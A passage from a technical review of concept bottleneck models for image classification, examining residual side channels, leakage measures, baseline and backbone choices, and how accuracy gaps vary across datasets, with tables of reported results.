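| With residual units | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| With residual units and intervention loss | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
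| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |

The residual units and the intervention loss together changed accuracy by less than one point on the complete concept sets, but added 19.2 points for birds and 23.4 for animals on the incomplete sets. A linear classifier using the nine true animal concepts reaches only 76.2% accuracy, so much of the full model's 91.8% must come from information those concepts do not express.

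With 22 bird attributes, the full model scored 68.2%, which also beat the black-box baseline by 3.4 points. But this baseline was narrower than the one used with all the attributes, and the wider baseline scored 68.6%, slightly above the full model.

Twenty yes/no units have more than a million combinations, so the residual units could in principle identify all 200 species without the concepts. The full model still responded to corrections, and exceeded 90% accuracy on birds once all 22 attributes were correct. It was more accurate than the CEM when users corrected only a few attributes, which is the more realistic case, though it had started 3.4 points ahead. Without the intervention loss, a version with 20 residual units still responded to corrections, but one with 500 hardly changed even when many concepts were corrected. With the loss, both sizes responded about equally. Corrections can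 therefore remain useful with a larger side channel if training penalises the model for not responding to them.

### Designs that base the label on concept scores alone

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use unlabelled capacity temporarily. They begin with a list of words whose vectors come from the vision-language model CLIP. They then add D unlabelled vectors, the rows of a matrix U, and a classifier R that reads the image's similarity to them:

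class scores = AWh + RUh

Each training step first trains A to predict the label from the named concepts alone, then freezes A and trains R and U to supply what is missing. This residual layer can use only D directions in the feature space, unlike the one in PCBM-h.

Shang and colleagues then replace the unlabelled vectors one at a time with vectors they can name. A new loss pulls each replacement towards the vectors of the words closest to it in a large list of nouns and adjectives. Once all the unlabelled vectors are gone, the label depends only on the scores of named concepts. Shang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to black-box models on several of their seven image datasets.

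However, the names are approximate, because the label loss also shapes each new vector and the naming loss rewards similarity to several words at once. A vector may therefore lie between "striped", "spotted" and "brown" without matching any of them. The scores are also continuous, so leakage remains possible even though the model no longer has a side channel.

Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, avoid the accuracy gap by keeping the black box's predictions. Their method, CBM-zero, maps the network's features to a concept space through an invertible function, so the original features can be recovered exactly. It then expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of concepts.

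A small linear example shows why no accuracy is lost. Suppose a network has two features, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and its score for a class is 3h₁ + h₂ = 7. Define two concepts as c₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 3 and c₂ = h₁ − h₂ = 1. The class score is then 2c₁ + c₂ = 7. The two formulas give the same score for every image, even if c₁ and c₂ are meaningless.

The concept values in CBM-zero determine the label, but the invertible map also preserves everything else in the features. The zero accuracy gap follows from this construction and does not show how well the concepts describe the task. Wang and colleagues report explanations of similar quality to those of other CBMs, a claim that only a test of the concepts themselves could support.

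### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra propose a way to measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They describe hybrids, CEMs and residual models with a single formula, in which c stands for the concepts and z for the contents of the side channel:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. Replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input disables the side channel, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same after this replacement. If 850 of 1,000 faces keep their label, the SIS is 85%.

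They tested five designs on two datasets. In CelebA, which contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs, the models predicted whether a face was labelled male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which don't contain enough information to determine the label. In MNIST-Addition, the label is the sum of two handwritten digits and the concepts identify the digits, so the concepts determine the label. All the models passed yes/no concept values rather than scores to the label predictor, which limits leakage.

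Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values. On MNIST-Addition, these included models with a flexible label predictor, such as CEMs, which did not need a side channel for the task. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. With this penalty, the flexible models could combine high accuracy with a high SIS on MNIST-Addition. Models with a simpler label predictor, such as a single linear layer, could not compute the sum without the side channel, so they could not be both accurate and independent of it. On CelebA, raising the SIS lowered accuracy by an amount that depended on the strength of the penalty. The penalty also made models more responsive to corrections.

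A model that combines concepts and unlabelled units in one linear layer reached a best CelebA accuracy of 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. With the penalty, the largest weights for predicting "young" shifted from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair. The 0.19-point drop probably understates how much accuracy a model would lose if it were made fully independent of its side channel, because the researchers selected the most accurate of the penalised models, and some of the penalties they tried were very weak.

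The SIS also makes no allowance for agreement by chance. If 75% of faces are labelled young, a perfect classifier that relies entirely on its side channel could still score 75% by answering "young" whenever the side channel is off. The comparison between penalised and unpenalised models is also uneven. Debot and Marra learned a suitable replacement for z during training for the penalised models, but typically used the average side-channel vector for the others. That average may be unlike anything the label predictor had seen, which may partly explain the unpenalised models' low scores. Debot and Marra also give a sampling error margin of 2 points for a test set of 1,000 inputs, but the formula they cite, Hoeffding's inequality, gives about 4.3 points at 95% confidence.

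Some models use the side channel to choose a rule to apply to the concepts. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) generates a logic rule for each input, and the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) selects one from a learned list. A user can read the rule but not the reason for choosing it. If five concepts all hold and DCR produces the rule "yes if all five hold", the user cannot tell why it did not produce "always yes", which would give the same answer without using the concepts. Debot and Marra therefore count the choice of rule as part of the side channel.

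Readable rules can also reduce accuracy. On birds, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* reports 81.8% accuracy for the CEM, but 70.4% for LICEM, a variant that applies a linear formula to the concept scores, and 19.8% for DCR. CMR reached about 0.5%, no better than guessing among 200 species. If the experiment used the usual species-level attributes, one rule per species would identify every bird from its true concepts, so CMR's result points to a failure in training or in predicting the concepts.

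## How the choice of baseline and backbone changes the gap

A CBM's accuracy gap can change sign when the baseline changes. On the bird benchmark, the black-box baselines in the experiments described so far range from 64.8% to 82.7% because researchers used different backbones, layer widths and training settings. The hard CBM that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained in 2022 reached 67.1%, 6.3 points below its own baseline. That is 15.6 points below the strongest baseline but 2.3 points above the weakest.

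### The baselines in use

Researchers compare CBMs with at least six kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | How it differs from the CBM | What the gap includes |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without the concept loss | Training objective only | The cost of making units match concepts |
| Same network without the narrow layer | Objective and layer width | Also the cost of compressing the features |
| Linear probe on frozen features | No concept layer | Everything lost between features and label |
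| Fully fine-tuned network | No concept layer, and training updates the backbone | Also the cost of freezing the backbone |
| Zero-shot classification | No training on the dataset's labels | The cost of the concepts minus the benefit of labelled data |
| Best published model | Possibly everything | Any difference in backbone, data or training |

The first two kinds gave almost the same accuracy in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment. But layer width can matter more when the layer is very narrow, as it did for the baseline in the residual CBM experiments.

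A linear probe suits CBMs built on a frozen backbone, because both models start from the same features. But some frozen backbones have already been trained on the target dataset. Tapli and colleagues use a ResNet-18 already trained on the bird dataset CUB, as does *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe on that network is close to a fully fine-tuned baseline, unlike a probe on general-purpose features.

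In zero-shot classification, a vision-language model such as CLIP picks the class whose name has the text vector closest to the image's vector. It needs no labelled images from the dataset, while a CBM's label predictor f learns from thousands. A CBM can therefore beat this baseline even if its concepts lose a lot of information.

Comparisons with published results often mix backbones. Tapli and colleagues report 86.7% on CUB for their own CBM, compared with 81.0% for Language in a Bottle (LaBo) and 74.3% for the label-free CBM, two earlier designs that use CLIP instead of human concept labels. They took the earlier figures from the original papers and used the best backbone they had tested for their own model. That backbone was ResNet-18 according to the main text, but the Perception Encoder, a much stronger vision model from 2025, according to the supplement. The supplement is more likely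 to be right, since the joint CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained with a ResNet-18 backbone reached only 72.6%. Much of the 12-point lead over the label-free CBM may therefore come from the backbone.

### One dataset, several gaps

The same researchers also ran a fairer comparison on ImageNet100, pairing four backbones with four vision-language models. In each CBM, the concept layer learns to reproduce the similarity that the vision-language model computes between an image and each concept's text. The table gives task accuracy and, in brackets, the gap to the linear probe on the same backbone.

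| Backbone | Linear probe | CLIP scores | SigLIP scores | FLAIR scores | SAIL scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% (2.1) | 90.1% (1.2) | 87.0% (4.3) | 85.6% (5.7) |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% (0.5) | 91.7% (1.0) | 89.7% (3.0) | 89.3% (3.4) |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% (0.4) | 93.7% (0.4) | 90.1% (4.0) | 88.4% (5.7) |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% (0.7) | 96.1% (0.4) | 93.8% (2.7) | 93.6% (3.0) |

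With matched backbones, every gap lies between 0.4 and 5.7 points. Mismatched backbones can produce a much wider range of results. The ResNet-50 CBM with SAIL scores is 11.0 points behind the Perception Encoder's probe, while the Perception Encoder CBM with SigLIP scores is 4.8 points ahead of the ResNet-50 probe.

Stronger backbones also make gaps look smaller because they leave fewer errors. With SigLIP scores, the gap falls from 1.2 points on ResNet-50 to 0.4 on the Perception Encoder. But the CBM makes 14% more errors than the probe on ResNet-50 and 12% more on the Perception Encoder, so the concept layer increases errors by about the same proportion on both.

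The gap also depends on the source of the concept scores. SAIL gives the largest gap on every backbone, although it separated relevant concepts from nonsense most clearly in Tapli and colleagues' entropy tests. The smaller gaps with CLIP and SigLIP might therefore reflect scores that carry more general information about the image rather than better concepts, though the experiment does not test this.

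Results on birds are similar. In *Clarity* (2026), Panousis and Marcos trained CBMs on the 312 per-image attributes of CUB, using a smaller and a larger version of CLIP as the backbone. Their most accurate CBM, which takes its concept scores from CLIP's similarities, improved from 76.6% to 83.2% task accuracy with the larger backbone. Their best CBM with a concept predictor trained on human labels improved from 73.5% to 80.0%. The concept scores, however, did not consistently become more accurate. Concept AUC rose from 54.0% to 56.5% for the similarities but fell from 88.2% to 85.9% for the trained predictor.

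### Why two linear layers act as one

Many recent CBMs, including post-hoc CBMs without a residual layer, apply a linear concept layer W to frozen features h and then a linear label layer A. With K concepts and d features, W has K rows and d columns, and

class scores = A(Wh) = (AW)h.

The product AW is a single matrix with one row for each class, so the CBM computes exactly what some linear probe would compute. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. (Adding constant terms to either layer does not change the argument.)

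The reverse also holds if W has at least d independent rows. Let P be the weights of any linear probe. WᵀW is then invertible, and the choice

A = P(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

gives AW = P. The CBM can therefore reproduce the probe's prediction for every image, and nothing in the calculation depends on the names of the concepts.

With two features, suppose a probe answers "gull" when 2h₁ − h₂ is positive. Take two concepts with names from Roman law, "emperors" and "magistrate", and give them the arbitrary scores

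emperors = h₁ + h₂, magistrate = h₁ + 2h₂.

The label layer can recover the probe with weights 5 and −3, because 5(h₁ + h₂) − 3(h₁ + 2h₂) = 2h₁ − h₂. For an image with features (3, 1), the concept scores are 4 and 5, and the class score is 20 − 15 = 5, the same as the probe's. A user would see that "emperors" counted strongly in favour of a gull and "magistrate" counted against it.

A linear CBM with only the first concept cannot copy the probe. The images (3, 1) and (0, 4) both score 4 for "emperors", but the probe gives them 5 and −4 and puts them in different classes. The number of independent concepts therefore limits what a linear CBM can copy.

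Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how quickly that limit disappears. For a concept layer filled with random numbers, they bound the expected squared error in copying a probe's score with weights w:

E(K) ≤ s(1 − K/d)‖w‖² if K < d, and E(K) = 0 if K ≥ d.

Here s is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls linearly with the number of concepts. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 370 random concepts would reduce the bound to 28% of its starting value, and 512 would reduce it to zero.

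Fewer concepts may be enough in practice. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that if the features vary in only m independent directions, they can be recovered exactly from m random concepts. For example, if a ResNet-50's 2,048 features varied in only 100 independent directions, 100 random concepts would be enough. Real features don't fit this assumption exactly. The researchers argue that these features lie close to a curved, low-dimensional surface, in which case recovering them may require a non-linear label predictor.

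The linearity problem means that task accuracy cannot show whether a model's concepts are named correctly, but it does not prove that the concepts are wrong. If a network's features encode "black wings" linearly, a linear concept layer can measure it correctly, and a linear label layer can use that measurement properly. Tapli and colleagues' claim that such models ignore the concept layer is therefore too strong.

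### Tests with meaningless concepts

Tapli and colleagues also trained CBMs on ImageNet100 using the random strings or Roman law terms from their entropy tests as concepts. Linear CBMs still exceeded 85% accuracy with either set, compared with 88.0% with relevant concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues skipped concept training by filling the concept layer with random numbers, freezing it and training only the label layer. On birds, everyday objects and synthetic shapes, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew. CBMs with trained concepts were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size. The researchers reported these results only in plots, so the exact margins are hard to read. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the original features from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as the layer grew, which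 matches what the algebra predicts.

A random layer of the same size is therefore a useful control. If a CBM trails the unconstrained network by two points and a model with the random layer trails it by three, the choice of concepts accounts for at most one point of the CBM's accuracy.

The number of concepts also helps explain why results for the same design differ so much between papers. Debole and colleagues limited several CBMs to the 112 annotated bird attributes, whereas the original evaluations used up to ten thousand concepts generated by a language model. LaBo had reached an accuracy of 81.0% with its own concepts, but its F1 score with the 112 attributes was 0.27. (F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.) The loss of several thousand concepts is a plausible cause of this drop, though the two studies may also have used different versions of CLIP. Debole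 and colleagues instead attribute the low score to LaBo's lack of a backbone trained on birds, which is less plausible as a cause of the drop because LaBo always works directly on CLIP's features and so lacked such a backbone in its original evaluation too.

### A non-linear layer and distillation

Tapli and colleagues propose two changes in their framework CBM-Suite. The first is to compute concept scores with two layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the concept and label layers can no longer be multiplied into one matrix. The second is distillation, which trains the CBM's label layer to match a teacher's probabilities for all classes as well as the correct label. The teacher is a linear probe. If it gives an image a 70% chance of being a wolf and a 25% chance of being a husky, the label layer learns the similarity between the two classes.

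The table gives results on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 backbone and SAIL scores. The linear probe reached 91.3%.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% (gap 3.3) | 90.4% (gap 0.9) |
| Non-linear | 82.3% (gap 9.0) | 85.6% (gap 5.7) |

The non-linear layer lowers accuracy by 5.7 points and distillation recovers 3.3 of them, so the complete method is still less accurate than the plain linear CBM. On Places365, distillation raises the non-linear model's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, which is still almost 12 points below the probe's 47.3%.

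The trade-off is that accuracy starts to depend on the concept set. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered the non-linear CBM's accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, but it was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

A ReLU cannot guarantee that a model depends on the meaning of its concepts, for two reasons. First, any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so a wide enough non-linear layer can still compute a linear function. Second, each training target is a similarity between a text vector and the vision-language model's image vector, and this similarity is linear in the image vector. If the concept layer learned its targets perfectly, the label layer would receive a linear transformation of the image vector and could use it to reproduce linear probes, as before.

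Distillation improves how the label layer uses the scores, including any information they leak, but it adds no information about concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need testing for leakage. They used the full method's training settings for the simpler versions, which may have put those versions at a disadvantage.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues try to limit leakage by restricting how many concepts the label layer can use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class in that layer. A bird model with 200 species and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. At an NEC of 5, each class's weights combine only five rows of W on average, so random rows are unlikely to reproduce a good probe.

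VLG-CBM's accuracy lead over earlier methods depends on the limit on the number of effective concepts (NEC). Across five benchmarks, the lead was 4.3 to 51.1 points at an NEC of 5 and 0.5 to 29.8 points when averaged over several limits. A CBM's accuracy gap thus varies with sparsity, and comparing a sparse CBM with a dense one mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of the limit.

A low NEC does not rule out leakage. With five weights per class, 200 species can still use hundreds of different concepts between them, and each concept score is still continuous. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with VLG-CBM's training labels. VLG-CBM labels each training image by using an object detector, Grounding DINO, to look only for the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class.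 If the list for crows includes "black wings" and the list for black terns does not, every black tern image is labelled "no black wings", whatever it shows. A concept listed for only one class can therefore identify that class, so a single effective concept may be enough to leak the class label.

De Santis and colleagues extend NEC to individual decisions with a measure called the number of contributing concepts. They also extract candidate concepts from the black box itself, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a small number of active units. The language model GPT-4.1 names each concept and labels about 1,000 images for it, and the CBM learns from those labels. They report higher accuracy than earlier CBMs at the same sparsity, and they say earlier designs often fall well short of their black boxes once researchers control for leakage.

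### Reporting concept quality beside accuracy

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept quality on synthetic images of a single shape with a known colour and texture. They compared an ordinary trained label layer with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. Because the fixed layer cannot adapt to distorted concept scores, its accuracy shows whether the scores match the concepts they are named after. With 36 classes, random guessing gives 2.8% accuracy.

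| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained label layer | Task accuracy, correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

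Task accuracy with a trained label layer was almost perfect in every row, so an accuracy gap would have been uninformative. Random labelling errors did little harm because, unlike systematic errors, they cancelled out during training. The proposed measure for detecting systematic errors correlates each labeller's errors with the network's features, but it ranked Grounding DINO as the best of the three automatic labellers, although its concepts gave by far the lowest accuracy under the correct rule. The size of the errors matters as well as their correlation with the features.

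Debole and colleagues found a similar difference between label and concept quality on real photographs. On birds, a label-free CBM and a CBM trained on human concept labels had almost equal F1 scores (0.68 and 0.69), but their concept AUCs were 0.25 and 0.91. On CelebA faces, the label-free model was better at the label (0.99 compared with 0.95) and worse at the concepts (0.41 compared with 0.75). The low AUC values need caution because guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.25 would mean that the model tends to score a concept higher when it is absent, unless the researchers calculated AUC on an unusual scale.

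Their leakage measure is also hard to interpret on birds. It averages how much better a classifier does with predicted concepts than with true ones, counting only positive differences. If the 112 bird attributes carry the usual species-level labels, a classifier given all the true concepts can identify every species, so predicted concepts cannot improve on it. The label-free CBM's leakage score of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that the model leaks little.

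Labels from foundation models vary greatly in quality between datasets. Measured against human labels, Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall on CUB, but 18% precision and 64% recall on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects. If Debole and colleagues followed VLG-CBM in asking the detector only about the concepts listed for each image's class, part of the high agreement on CUB would come from the lists for each species and not from detection.

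Panousis and Marcos combine concept quality and task accuracy in one number, Clarity. Precision is the share of a model's active concepts that are truly present in the image, and sparsity is the share of all concepts that are inactive. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the two with task accuracy:

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision)

A harmonic mean stays low if any part is low, so high accuracy cannot make up for wrong concepts. The table compares models on the per-image bird attributes.

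| Model | Task accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Reported Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarities, most accurate version | 83.2% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Trained concept predictor, clearest version | 77.5% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Standard CBM | 61.7% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The most accurate model had the wrong concept in 85% of cases. The post-hoc CBM's precision was 0.11, barely better than the precision of about 0.09 expected from picking attributes at random. That estimate is based on two example photographs in the paper, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes.

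The standard CBM's reported Clarity of 0.63 matches what the formula gives when sparsity is left out. Including sparsity would raise it to 0.71, almost level with the best model, although the standard CBM's task accuracy is nearly 16 points lower. Two models with the same Clarity can therefore have very different accuracy gaps, so Clarity cannot replace its three components.

Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants the active concepts for an image and asked whether the model had classified it correctly. Participants' average trust in each model correlated very strongly with clarity (r = 0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). Trust correlated negatively with task accuracy (−0.47), but the reported p-values imply a sample of only eight models, so this could be chance.

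### What a comparable gap figure must state

The choice of concept weight, λ, can also change the gap. Selecting λ for validation accuracy favours models that leak, and the values used in the bird experiments range from 0.01 to 5. Reporting both task and concept accuracy for several values of λ would show how much a small gap depends on that choice.

Measuring small gaps also requires repeated training runs. Tapli and colleagues averaged their distillation results over ten runs and Debole and colleagues used five, but the table of backbones above gives no spread for gaps as small as 0.4 points. Repeated runs do not remove the uncertainty from a limited test set. An accuracy of 80% on CUB's 5,794 test photographs has a 95% margin of error of about one point. Comparing two models photograph by photograph usually gives a narrower margin for the gap, because the models make many of the same mistakes.

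A gap is comparable with others only if the researchers state:

- the dataset and test split, and whether the concept labels are class-level or instance-level;
- the type of baseline and its accuracy;
- the backbone of each model, its pretraining data and whether training updated it;
- the number of concepts and features, whether both layers are linear, and the accuracy of a random concept layer of the same size;
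- the number of effective concepts, and how they chose λ or any sparsity penalty;
- the quality of the concepts, measured against human labels where these exist;
- the number of training runs and the variation between them.

Tapli and colleagues report that a distilled non-linear CBM averaged 85.5% on ImageNet100 over ten runs, 5.8 points below a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features. GPT-3 generated the model's concepts, and the concept scores came from SAIL. They do not report the number of effective concepts or check the concept scores against human labels, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 85.5% depends on the named concepts.

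## Number of classes and fine-grained difficulty

Tapli and colleagues' distilled CBM trailed its linear probe by about twice as many points on the 365 classes of Places365 as on the 100 classes of ImageNet100. One possible reason is that the gap grows with the number of classes. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) explains its own model's weaker results on ImageNet and PASCAL-Part this way, as these datasets have many more labels and concepts than the others it uses. Another is that the gap depends on how similar the classes are.

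### One design on five datasets

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested one design on datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. They asked GPT-3 to list features of each class, then removed near-duplicates, class names and concepts absent from the training images. They trained a linear layer to turn the backbone's features into concept scores that follow CLIP's image-text similarities, and a sparse label layer that used 25 to 35 concepts per class. Because GPT-3 listed features for every class, the number of concepts grew roughly in line with the number of classes.

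| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Baseline accuracy | Gap | Gap as share of baseline accuracy | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 88.8% | 2.4 points | 2.7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 70.1% | 5.0 points | 7.1% | 17% |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 76.7% | 2.4 points | 3.1% | 10% |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 4.9 points | 10.0% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 76.1% | 4.2 points | 5.5% | 18% |

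The accuracy gap does not consistently grow with the number of classes. It is the same for CIFAR-10 and CUB, although CUB has 20 times as many classes, and it is smaller for ImageNet than for Places365. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.3 points, so chance variation in training does not explain the pattern.

The ranking of datasets also depends on how the gap is measured. Places365 has the largest gap as a share of baseline accuracy, because the baseline is right less than half the time. But it has the smallest relative increase in errors, with the CBM making 9% more than the baseline, compared with 21% more on CIFAR-10.

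The five rows involve three backbones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share one, and the gap was twice as large on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Places365 and ImageNet share a ResNet-50 already trained on the ImageNet classes, which may be why the gap was smaller on ImageNet than on Places365.

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a baseline with the same limit on weights per class as the CBM, and concluded from this comparison that the CBM does not reduce accuracy. The CBM scored 3.4 to 6.8 points higher than this sparse baseline on the CIFAR datasets and Places365, but 1.7 points lower on CUB and 2.4 lower on ImageNet. It trailed only where the backbone had been pretrained on the dataset's own labels, so backbone pretraining distinguishes the gains from the losses better than the number of classes does.

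### Why close neighbours matter

In principle, even a short concept list can distinguish many classes. A model that never made a mistake would need at least eight yes/no concepts to distinguish 200 species, and only ten to distinguish 1,000. A model that makes mistakes may need more, because a wrong concept is more likely to lead to the wrong class when fewer concepts separate the classes.

Suppose a hard CBM gets each attribute wrong in 3.4% of photographs, the average error rate of Koh and colleagues' independent bird model. It then picks the species whose attribute list is closest to its predictions. Species A has one close neighbour, species B, which differs from it only in having a red belly. Whenever the model gets the belly wrong, its predictions are closer to B's list than to A's, so it mistakes A for B in 3.4% of A's photographs.

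If A has 20 such neighbours, each differing in a different attribute, the model names A correctly only when all 20 attributes are right. With independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 50%.

Distant species add almost no error. Suppose the dataset also contains 180 species that each differ from A in ten attributes. To confuse A with one of them, the model would have to get at least five of those ten wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 photographs. All 180 together add less than 0.2 points of error. Even when a neighbour differs in three attributes instead of one, the model confuses A with it only 0.3% of the time.

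The 50% figure assumes that attribute errors are independent. If all 20 attributes always fail together, for example because a branch hides the bird, only 3.4% of photographs have any errors. If no two errors ever occur in the same photograph, the figure is 68%. Errors in trained bird models probably cluster, as their species accuracy suggests. In the extreme case, a network that predicts the species and then looks up its attributes confuses the same species as an ordinary classifier, so similar classes don't widen its accuracy gap.

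The calculation also gives the CBM's error rather than the accuracy gap between the CBM and the black-box baseline. Similar species raise the baseline's error too, so the gap grows only if they raise the CBM's error more.

More classes do not necessarily make individual concepts harder to predict. Panousis and Marcos trained the same kind of attribute predictor on the bird dataset CUB and on SUN, which has 700 kinds of scene and 102 attributes. With the smaller CLIP backbone, the predictors reached an AUC of 88.2% on bird attributes and 95.3% on scene attributes. Panousis and Marcos explain the difference by the finer distinctions that bird attributes require.

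### Eleven datasets on one backbone

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine CBM designs with a linear probe on eleven datasets. Every method used CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone and the same data splits, and each design kept its own way of finding concepts, so the comparison across datasets is much cleaner than the 2023 one.

The paper does not list the number of concepts for each dataset, but a reader can recover it from the reported efficiency score:

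score = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25

Here m is the number of concepts and k is the minimum number of yes/no concepts needed to tell the classes apart. On skin lesions, k is 3, and the label-free CBM has an accuracy of 70.2% and a score of 56.8%. So log₃ m = (0.702 / 0.568)⁴ ≈ 2.33, which gives m ≈ 13. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 4,600 concepts, close to the 4,505 in the original experiment. Rounding in the published scores makes these estimates uncertain by up to about 6%.

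| Dataset | Classes | Label-free concepts (estimated) | Linear probe | Label-free gap | Gap as share of probe accuracy | Average gap of nine designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 13 | 79.8% | 9.6 points | 12.0% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 160 | 88.5% | 1.2 points | 1.4% | 1.3 points |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 45 | 450 | 85.4% | 0.9 points | 1.1% | 1.6 points |
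| DTD (textures) | 47 | 160 | 71.8% | 3.3 points | 4.6% | 0.9 points |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 120 | 42.5% | 6.3 points | 14.8% | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,130 | 69.8% | 1.0 points | 1.4% | 2.2 points |
| Food-101 | 101 | 380 | 82.7% | 5.0 points | 6.0% | 1.8 points |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 101 | 1,040 | 81.0% | 1.0 points | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 220 | 97.4% | 3.0 points | 3.1% | 1.7 points |
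| CUB | 200 | 280 | 67.4% | 8.8 points | 13.1% | 3.1 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,600 | 72.6% | 5.1 points | 7.0% | 3.7 points |

For the label-free CBM, the rank correlation between the number of classes and the accuracy gap is only 0.16. Leaving out the skin lesion dataset raises it to 0.55, so with eleven datasets, a single one can change the correlation this much.

Five of the datasets have 100 to 102 classes, so they can be used to test the effect of class similarity separately from the number of classes. The label-free CBM lost 3.0 to 6.3 points on aircraft, food and flowers, whose classes look alike, but only 1.0 point on each of CIFAR-100 and UCF101, whose classes are more varied. This fits the neighbour calculation well, but the other designs do not show the same pattern. In six of the nine, the average gap on the three fine-grained datasets was no larger than on the two varied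 ones, and in two others it was larger by less than half a point.

The label-free CBM may differ because of how many concepts it had. It used about 120 for 100 aircraft models, but more than 1,000 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Similar classes share most of their features, so removing duplicate concepts probably leaves fewer of them. CLIP's ResNet-50 produces 1,024 features, and a linear concept layer with 120 outputs has to discard much of their information. The number of concepts is not the only factor, however, since the gap on ImageNet was 5.1 points with about 4,600 concepts.

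Skin lesions are the clearest case of few classes and a large gap. The label-free CBM lost 9.6 points with 13 concepts, well above the theoretical minimum of three for seven classes. LM4CV, which selects a small set of attributes from a language model's suggestions, lost 13.0 points with about 35 concepts. Designs that tie the number of concepts to the number of classes can therefore have a large gap because there are few classes. However, VLG-CBM matched the probe with only about 32 concepts, although its training labels depend on each image's class.

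DN-CBM uses the same 8,192 concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, for every dataset. Its accuracy gap ranged from −2.7 to 1.2 points, with no clear trend across datasets with 7 to 1,000 classes. This shows that having many classes does not by itself create a gap. But DN-CBM has eight times as many concepts as features, so its concept layer can preserve nearly everything a linear probe would use. The result therefore does not show that the named concepts are enough to tell the classes apart.

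The average gap over all nine designs grows from 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.7 on ImageNet. Much of this growth comes from one design, DCBM, which lost 15.6 points on ImageNet. Without it, the ImageNet average is 2.2 points. *DCBM* (2024) reports that the same design, with a larger CLIP backbone, stays within 6% of the linear probe on all the datasets tested.

The figures in Zhao and colleagues also call for some caution, because their summary gives the label-free CBM an average accuracy of 72.9%, while its eleven published results average 72.2%.

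### Similar and dissimilar classes in equal numbers

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) includes two datasets with ten classes each. Imagenette contains easily distinguished ImageNet categories, while Dogs-10 contains dog breeds, among them three retrievers and two kinds of sled dog. The backbone was the same CLIP variant for both.

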